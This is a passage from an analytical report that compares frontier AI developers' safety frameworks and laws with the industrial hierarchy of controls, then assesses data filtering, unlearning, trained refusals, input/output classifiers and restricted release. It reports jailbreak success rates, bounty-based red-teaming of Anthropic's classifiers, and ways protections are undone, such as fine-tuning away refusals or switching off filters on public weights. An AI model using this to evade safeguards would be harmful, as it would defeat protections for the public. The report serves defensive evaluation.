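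Anthropic later softened the change. Since April, the policy has said the company may refrain from training or deploying a model in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The postponement Amodei announced in November seems to have been a voluntary step of this kind.

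The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This resembles the principle of justification in radiation protection, but a Risk Report mainly covers models already deployed to the public or to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer use the report when they decide on further development, so it can influence the next training run, although the policy doesn't require a separate report before each run.

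Reactions were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment without lowering any existing mitigation. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety pledge was worth much. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

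### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could open new routes, for instance by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release the model.

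At the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's rule requires a halt only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI can therefore stop a training run partway or decline to start the next one, but the rule would not keep it from starting the run that first produces a Critical capability. By the time the rule applies, the company already has a checkpoint that it must guard.

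In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. A company that revises a rule just as its models reach the threshold may be improving an outdated rule or loosening one that has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily tell which unless the company publishes its changes and its reasons.

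Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes when the company will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment" after the model has reached what the company calls a critical capability level. One example is when mitigations have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. Another concerns the security of the model's weights, which Google DeepMind may consider adequate if it matches the security others apply to similar models.

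These are examples of when to continue, and they imply a halt only where none of them applies. A single developer can reasonably compare its security with that of other companies, since a thief can steal the weights from whichever company guards them worst. But if every developer did this, they could all keep the same poor security. Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about several of the frameworks.

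### Safety cases before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities emerge at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

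*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) connected safety cases with training before OpenAI did. It proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes OpenAI's proposed review process for frontier training runs. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a run, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, partly through their performance reviews. If staff did not acknowledge an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Staff would also need an easy way to trace where the company had used a misaligned model, for instance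 to generate training data for another model, so that they could undo the effects.

By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

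Safety cases shift the burden of proof to the team that wants to continue training. The Preparedness Framework's halt rule lets training continue until the company finds that a model has reached the Critical level, whereas the September guidelines stop training until the team has shown that it may continue. However, the guidelines concern how to train safely, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents, so a team could make an excellent safety case without showing that the model is needed. They also apply to reinforcement learning, which starts after a model has been pre-trained.

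A later proposal from OpenAI would also apply to other developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a defined capability limit. At the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

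The proposed limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each fragment that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity suits a decision about training because developers can forecast it fairly well from smaller runs. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

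OpenAI does treat abstention as the default for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors without people directing them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI adds that the decision should also depend on informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks. This is close to Adamala and her colleagues' position on mirror bacteria.

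### European law

The European Union's AI Act ranks safety measures, but only for what it calls high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These steps are nearly the same as those in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and they too assume that the provider is making the product.

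The limit of technical feasibility seems stricter than reasonable practicability, since it does not mention cost. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Abandoning the system is not one of the measures to consider under the article, even if nothing else would remove a risk. The provider must still judge the remaining risk acceptable, and one that cannot honestly do so might have no lawful way to sell the system. Similarly, British safety law can leave an employer unable to continue, even though it never orders the employer to close.

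Article 5 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to rejecting a whole activity. It prohibits certain practices, such as harmful forms of social scoring, however well the provider designs the system. Legislators decided in advance that the benefits did not justify the harm. Most of these prohibitions apply to selling, supplying or using a system, and none forbids training a general-purpose model.

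The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which cover frontier models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice could arrive before training begins, but they don't need the Commission's approval to start.

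The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Under Measure 4.2 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, they must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

This is the clearest condition on development in any of these texts. It applies before a limit is reached as well as after, and the default is not to proceed. But signatories define acceptable risk themselves, in tiers based mainly on what their models can do. The Code also doesn't require them to consider whether they need the model. Signing is voluntary, although developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

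### American state law and the NIST framework

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law does not require the framework to cover the decision to train, and it does not require developers to refrain from training. As Stelling and colleagues note, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

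An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before they began training a covered model. Even these requirements covered how to prepare for a training run and did not address whether it should happen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This clause also did not restrict training. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, which relies mainly on disclosure.

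The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places the decision much earlier. Organisations first map the context, purpose and likely effects of a system. The results should inform an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it. After measuring the risks, managers determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. They also consider viable alternatives that don't use AI. If the risks are unacceptable, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them.

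NIST's framework calls for a decision on whether to proceed at the start and again after testing. It covers all kinds of AI, from a bank's credit model to a chatbot, and sets no limit on acceptable risk.

| Text | What can stop development | When development may continue | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No mitigation can keep risk below a threshold | When mitigations can do so | The company |
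| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Security is too weak for the model's capabilities | When Anthropic meets the standard | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its rivals are careful, and its own safety argument falls short | When the argument is strong enough, or the lead has gone | Anthropic |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A model reaches the Critical level | When OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
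| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | Implied if a model at a critical level poses unacceptable risk | When the company considers the risk acceptable | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | No satisfactory safety case for the run | When no reviewer objects | Senior managers |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be | When measures have made it acceptable | The signatory, under the Commission's supervision |
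| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer's own framework provides | As that framework provides | The developer, with fines for violations |
| NIST's framework | A "no-go" at the start, or unacceptable risk later | When the organisation can manage the risk | The organisation |

### The case for considering abstention last

Developers have a reasonable argument for this order, part of which is that they know little about a model's capabilities before training it. They can forecast its perplexity, but they can't reliably forecast whether it will be able to hack into a bank or help make a pathogen. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. A developer that had to decide before training would have no checkpoint to test, so it would be guessing, and a cautious guess would stop many harmless models.

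Whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks depends on the risk that remains after mitigation, so it makes sense to work out the mitigations first. A developer that refused to train because of the unmitigated risk would lose benefits that it might have obtained safely. Another reason to consider safeguards before deciding not to train is that abstaining protects the public less if another developer trains a similar model.

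A conditional halt can also encourage safety work. If a company must stop unless its security meets a set standard, its engineers and sales staff will both want the security work finished. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with this effect and hopes to preserve it through public goals. A rule that forbade the next model unconditionally would give staff less reason to build the safeguards.

Occupational safety law also offers some support for leaving the decision not to train until last, since regulators usually consider closing an activity only after every other option. If forgoing a training run is risk avoidance rather than elimination, a developer that considers it last hasn't necessarily skipped elimination, the top level of the hierarchy.

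### The case against

The main objection is that most frameworks let a developer pass over elimination, the top level of the hierarchy, without recording why it needs a new frontier model or why a smaller or narrower one wouldn't do. An employer who chooses ventilation over removing a solvent should be able to explain why the work needs the solvent. Bayer left the quantity of stored methyl isocyanate out of its comparison of production methods in 2010, and a developer that never writes down its alternatives can overlook them just as easily.

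Most frameworks also call for a decision to stop when it is hardest to take, after tests have shown that a model is dangerous. By then the developer has spent the money and has employees and perhaps customers waiting. Staff may already have used the model, and the developer can only delete or contain it, whereas forgoing the run would have prevented the new weights from existing.

Rules that require evidence of danger before a halt can also let uncertain cases through. In a hypothetical set of 100 planned runs, 20 have inadequate safeguards, and tests expose half of those 20. If the rule is to stop a run only when tests show its safeguards to be inadequate, the other ten go ahead.

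Now suppose that each team has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Teams succeed in 70% of the cases where the safeguards are adequate and, by mistake, in 5% of the cases where they aren't. Only one run goes ahead with inadequate safeguards, but the rule delays 24 runs that would have been safe. Which rule is better depends on how much worse an unsafe run is than a delayed safe one. If an unsafe run could cause a catastrophe, the second rule is easy to defend.

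Safety cases answer the objection about the burden of proof, because they place that burden on the developer. They do not answer the separate objection about order, since they leave the purpose of the training run unexamined.

The arguments for considering abstention last are convincing against giving up frontier development, but much weaker against looking for substitutes. A developer can ask what a model is for, and whether an existing model, a smaller run or a model trained only on protein structures would serve, without knowing exactly what the new model will be able to do. Employers are expected to ask the equivalent question about a solvent, even though regulators rarely ask them to close. Requiring a short written answer before each large run would restore that step without making the developer justify its whole business. The answer could become a formality, but it would at least give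 outside reviewers a claim to check.

### Whether a promise not to train is an administrative control

A model that hasn't been trained can't be stolen, so it needs no safeguards against theft. But a promise not to train a model next year protects people only if the company's leaders keep it, which makes it an administrative control.

A voluntary framework may even be weaker than an ordinary administrative control. In the workshop that cleans parts in benzene, the manager decides who may enter the cleaning room, the staff follow the rule, and an inspector can check that they do. Under a voluntary framework, the executives who must obey the rule also interpret it and can propose changing it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. This requirement slows changes but did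 not prevent one in February 2026.

People disagreed about whether the old pledge had ever been binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy did bind the company. Both accounts could be accurate, because the policy could have allowed changes that staff did not expect when they described it as binding.

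Law can make it harder for a developer to break a promise in its framework. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their published frameworks and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but a public violation could also damage a company's reputation.

However, the legal duty may not cover the most important promises, because a company could keep a pledge about training in a voluntary policy and leave it out of the document that a regulator can enforce. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices. The new document applies to models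 that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

Under the September guidelines for reinforcement learning, a run pauses automatically if nobody answers an alert. This makes the pause closer to an engineering control, whereas a manager's veto is administrative because it works only if the manager uses it. The pause protects against inattention, but not against managers who acknowledge the alert and let the run continue.

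## Safeguards built into the model and its service

A developer that goes ahead with a training run can consider technical measures before it sets rules for users. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, suppress a capability the model has already learned, train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen the finished service's inputs and outputs.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adapts an order of safeguards from ISO/IEC Guide 51, with data filtering first. Unlearning and trained refusals act on the model, while classifiers and monitors act on the system around it. Documentation and incident reports help other people respond to the risk. This order is based on the assumption that a product's built-in properties tend to stay effective, whereas guards can fail and users may ignore instructions.

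The paper gives reason to doubt that this reasoning applies to AI. Researchers seem able to keep knowledge of a complex scientific field out of a model by controlling its training data, but the same approach doesn't reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore can't assume that addressing a hazard at its source will work better than filtering the finished service.

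### Filtering the training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, so the obvious way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to remove texts about it beforehand. Software has to sort the texts because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their full procedure had four steps:

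1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects.
2. A simple program searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
3. A small language model, trained on 198,184 examples, read the other documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material.
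4. The program removed the documents that scored above a threshold and kept the rest.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one on the unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the third step and removed every document flagged by the list of terms, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage.

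The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to the hazardous kind. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder format that required the model to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not appear to decline.

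The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models protected only after pre-training could resist. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all.

But the filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. In a test of 1,000 questions, they did well when the relevant scientific abstract came with the question. A model with a search tool might therefore look up the information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little.

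The models in this experiment were small and had no training as chatbots. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer some evidence on what happens as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. When they removed tokens, their largest model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but frontier models are far larger than any in the study.

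The durability of the protection depends on the attacker's resources. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker had a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not very many, but expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computing. The harmless research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests.

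Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that predict protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of different sizes. As the filtered models grew, they gained only about 36% of the usual improvement in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but almost all of it for other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

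### Where filtering works less well

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small share of the training documents, whereas tendencies, such as being ready to insult people or comply with harmful requests, need no precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text.

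Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Filtering out dangerous knowledge may not have the same drawback. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to miss requests it should refuse.

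Cyberattacks are a harder case for filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. Much of what helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a programmer fix it. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed cybersecurity incidents, so the best-supported use of filtering does not cover the hazard that most worried the company that year.

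Developers' filtering is hard to assess because they often don't report how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training.

### Whether filtering eliminates the hazard

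Filtering can reasonably be called elimination. If the hazard is a particular body of knowledge, filtering removes it at its source and still gives the developer a general-purpose model, which was the purpose of the training run. Ideally, the developer loses only one capability, rather than every capability of the new model as it would by forgoing the run.

Filtering could also count as substitution, since the developer trains a safer model in place of a more dangerous one. NIOSH's advice to compare a substitute's risks with those of the original would then apply. A model trained on little data about viruses is less useful for making bioweapons but may also be less useful for designing vaccines.

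The experiments best fit a third description, that filtering reduces the hazard. The filter misses some documents, and a model can sometimes infer facts that no single document states. The model also keeps the general skill needed to work with hazardous information if it is given some. Filtering is close to Kletz's principle of minimising, since the model holds less of the dangerous material. If a capability depended entirely on facts the filter had caught, filtering would eliminate the hazard from that capability, but a developer would have trouble proving that the filter had caught them all.

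Filtering training data is still a form of inherently safer design. It doesn't rely on detecting or responding to dangerous requests, because the model lacks much of the knowledge needed to answer them. But the people who define the unwanted material must do so correctly before training, and they may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean starting again.

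### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to suppress a capability the model has already acquired. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which many researchers class as unlearning. Circuit breaking uses a collection of harmless text and a collection of hazardous text. As a model processes text, its layers produce activations, lists of numbers that represent the content. Further training keeps the activations for harmless text much as they were and pushes those for hazardous text in an unrelated direction, so that the model can no longer use them.

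Circuit breaking performed about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, and was better at stopping the model from using hazardous information included in a question. But it quickly lost its effect when the researchers trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, so a customer could accidentally undo the protection by adapting the model. Filtering and circuit breaking together protected against a wider range of attacks than either did alone, although no combination withstood all of them.

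The likely reason is that unlearning mostly blocks access to the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, sealing asbestos behind a board protects people only until somebody drills through it. Unlearning is therefore closer to an engineering control than to elimination. It is a passive barrier, meaning nobody has to switch it on, and it works as long as nobody alters the weights or finds a way around it.

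*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies durability as the main problem. A measure that is easy to reverse can give a developer unjustified confidence and lead it to release a model it would otherwise have held back. A developer that has used unlearning therefore needs to test whether the capability comes back, as well as whether it seems to have gone.

### Trained refusals

Most developers also use reinforcement learning to teach their models to refuse dangerous requests. Beam's developer used two models as teachers for the final model: one it had trained on safety data and one trained for general capability.

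A model that refuses a dangerous request still has the full capability in its weights. The safeguard works only if the model recognises each dangerous request and responds as it was trained to, even when the request looks unlike anything in its training. In automated tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic model with no other protection refused only 14% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It would presumably refuse a much higher share of plainly worded dangerous requests. In a public competition described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

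Refusals have weaknesses even when nobody is trying to get around them. Models tend to behave less safely in languages with little training data. The people who judge a model's answers make mistakes, and training a model to win their approval can teach it to flatter users. Developers also tend to test short exchanges, but some harms, such as damage to a user's mental health, build up over months of conversation.

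A trained refusal is better classed as an active engineering control, like a detector that closes a valve, because it requires nothing of the user, although one could argue that it is an administrative control because the model follows a rule much as an employee does. It is weak against someone trying to defeat it. In Anthropic's test, the model failed to stop more than eight in ten jailbreaks, whereas engineers commonly assume that an operator will miss one alarm in ten.

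### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A developer that runs its model as a service can add classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic bases its classifiers on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The example constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers in each category, and software translates, rewords and disguises them so that the classifiers learn from more varied examples.

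The 2025 system had two classifiers. The first read each request before the model answered. The second scored the answer as the model wrote it and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some people did extract harmful information. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did.

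The second test was automated and covered an improved version meant for everyday use. This version blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. Further testing of the earlier design had shown that some harmful answers look innocent unless read with the request. The new system therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the request.

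To save computation, the system first checked traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the activations the guarded model has already produced. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores for those exchanges. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each caught some of what the other missed. At Bhopal, by contrast, the failures of the layers of protection were correlated.

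The table compares the versions that Anthropic tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
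| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gives.

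The gain in robustness is less certain, because the estimate rests on a single vulnerability. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the same rate would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

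Classifiers protect only against content they have learned to recognise. Anthropic's tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about protection against cyberattacks or a model that misbehaves while doing a permitted task. Monitoring covers more kinds of behaviour, but it reduces risk only if a person or an automatic mechanism intervenes in time after an alert.

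### What remains, and what has to keep working

The same two questions that classify safeguards in a chemical plant also separate these measures.

| Measure | What remains of the hazard | What must keep working, or who must keep complying | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | General skills, facts the filter missed, and the ability to use information from elsewhere | Nothing at the time of use, unless someone retrains the model or supplies the information | Inherent, as a reduction |
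| Unlearning | Probably most of the knowledge, in a form that is harder to reach | The suppression has to survive later training and attacks | Passive engineering control |
| Trained refusals | The full capability | The model has to recognise each dangerous request and refuse it | Active engineering control |
| Input and output classifiers | The full capability | The classifiers have to run on all traffic, recognise harmful content and stop it in time | Active engineering control |

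A measure's class doesn't determine how well it protects people. A good classifier, for example, may prevent more harm than a poor filter on the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' results support using several measures together. A classifier also depends on the software around it. During the 2025 tests, the output classifier worked, but an error in the surrounding software let participants see a little more text after it had flagged an answer.

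### Why a software barrier differs from a machine guard

Machine guards mostly protect against accidents, so engineers can estimate how often a guard will fail and expect roughly the same rate next year. A classifier's failure rate is harder to predict because people study its mistakes and look for ways around it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually develop new methods.

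This changes what a failure rate means. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one attempt in 198,000 succeeds on average, a person who tries once will almost certainly fail, but a group that tries 198,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The group can then reuse and share the successful method, which may work nearly every time until the developer fixes the barrier. By contrast, when a guard that fails once in 1,000 uses does fail, it is no more likely to fail the next time, provided that someone has repaired it. A classifier's test results therefore can't simply replace the failure rates that process engineers multiply together.

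A classifier also has to interpret text, whereas a machine guard blocks a hand regardless of the person's intent. A doctor and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, so a stricter classifier will block more questions from doctors.

Workers sometimes remove physical guards to save time, which critics can cite against this distinction. But these workers usually want to finish the job and are among the first to get hurt, whereas someone who defeats a classifier may want what it was blocking, and other people bear the harm. A bank vault is perhaps a closer comparison than a machine guard, because its designers also expect somebody to try to break in.

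An advantage of software safeguards is that a developer can correct a weakness for every user at once, whereas a manufacturer with 10,000 faulty machine guards has to replace each one. The developer can also search its records for earlier cases in which someone exploited the weakness.

This advantage lasts only while the developer runs the service. Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can easily switch off filters outside the model. A classifier released with public weights is therefore an administrative control, because it protects people only if whoever runs the model chooses to leave it on.

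## Withholding release and restricting access

A developer can keep a classifier on only while it runs the model itself, so how it releases a model determines which safeguards can last. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed release a "false dichotomy".

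### From internal use to published weights

The most restrictive option is for a developer to limit a model to its own staff. The developer can also give access to a small group of vetted users, such as security companies, or run a hosted service that anyone can sign up for. In all three cases, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The most open option is to publish the weights.

| Choice | Who holds the weights | Who can run the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
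|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | Its staff and any testers it invites | Yes, it can release the model later or delete it |
| A small group of vetted users | The developer | Staff and approved organisations | Yes, by closing accounts |
| A hosted service open to all | The developer | Anyone who signs up | Yes, by closing the service |
| Published weights | Everyone who downloads a copy | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | No |

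Hosted services differ in how much they let users do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes services that people can use only through an application from those that accept requests from customers' own software. Some services also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes. Customers never receive the weights, but this training can weaken the model's refusals, so a fine-tuning service gives users more access to the model's hazardous capabilities than a chatbot does.

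People often call published models "open source" even when the developer releases only the weights and withholds the training code and data, but the weights are enough for someone planning misuse.

Closing an account ends a customer's access but doesn't undo earlier use, so a customer who has already obtained attack code still has it. Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* in The Indian Express.

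### The case for calling a restriction administrative

NIOSH lists limits on access to hazardous areas among its administrative controls. A restricted release seems to be the same kind of measure, because the company decides who may use the model but doesn't change what the model can do.

The company can also reverse its decision. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the US government. It did so at the government's request and expected to release the model more widely within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). In November it gave a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers and again planned to admit more over the following weeks.

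Developers face commercial pressure to admit more customers to a restricted model, whereas employers have no sales incentive to let people past a machine guard. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

Vetting also relies on people at every stage. The developer's staff have to judge which organisations to trust, and each approved organisation has to supervise its own employees.

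### The case for calling it isolation

Ireland's Health and Safety Authority puts locked storage under isolation, two levels above administrative controls in its version of the hierarchy. Withholding a model's weights is similar, because someone who doesn't have them can't run the model, whatever they know or intend. For this to work, the public doesn't have to follow a rule or even know that the model exists.

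The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as providing a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, where the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

A well-secured hosted service also has most of the features that NIOSH looks for in an engineering control. The barrier is built into the service from the start, keeps the weights from users and needs no action from them. Tampering is difficult but not impossible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions encrypting checkpoints, which a thief could not use without the key, and isolating internal development systems more strictly.

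A company can lift the restriction at will, but that is a weak argument against this view. An employer can unlock a chemical store or unscrew a machine guard, and both are still physical barriers until someone does. How easily a control can be removed affects how long the protection will last, but doesn't show whether the control relies on people's compliance while it is in place.

### What would stop someone without permission

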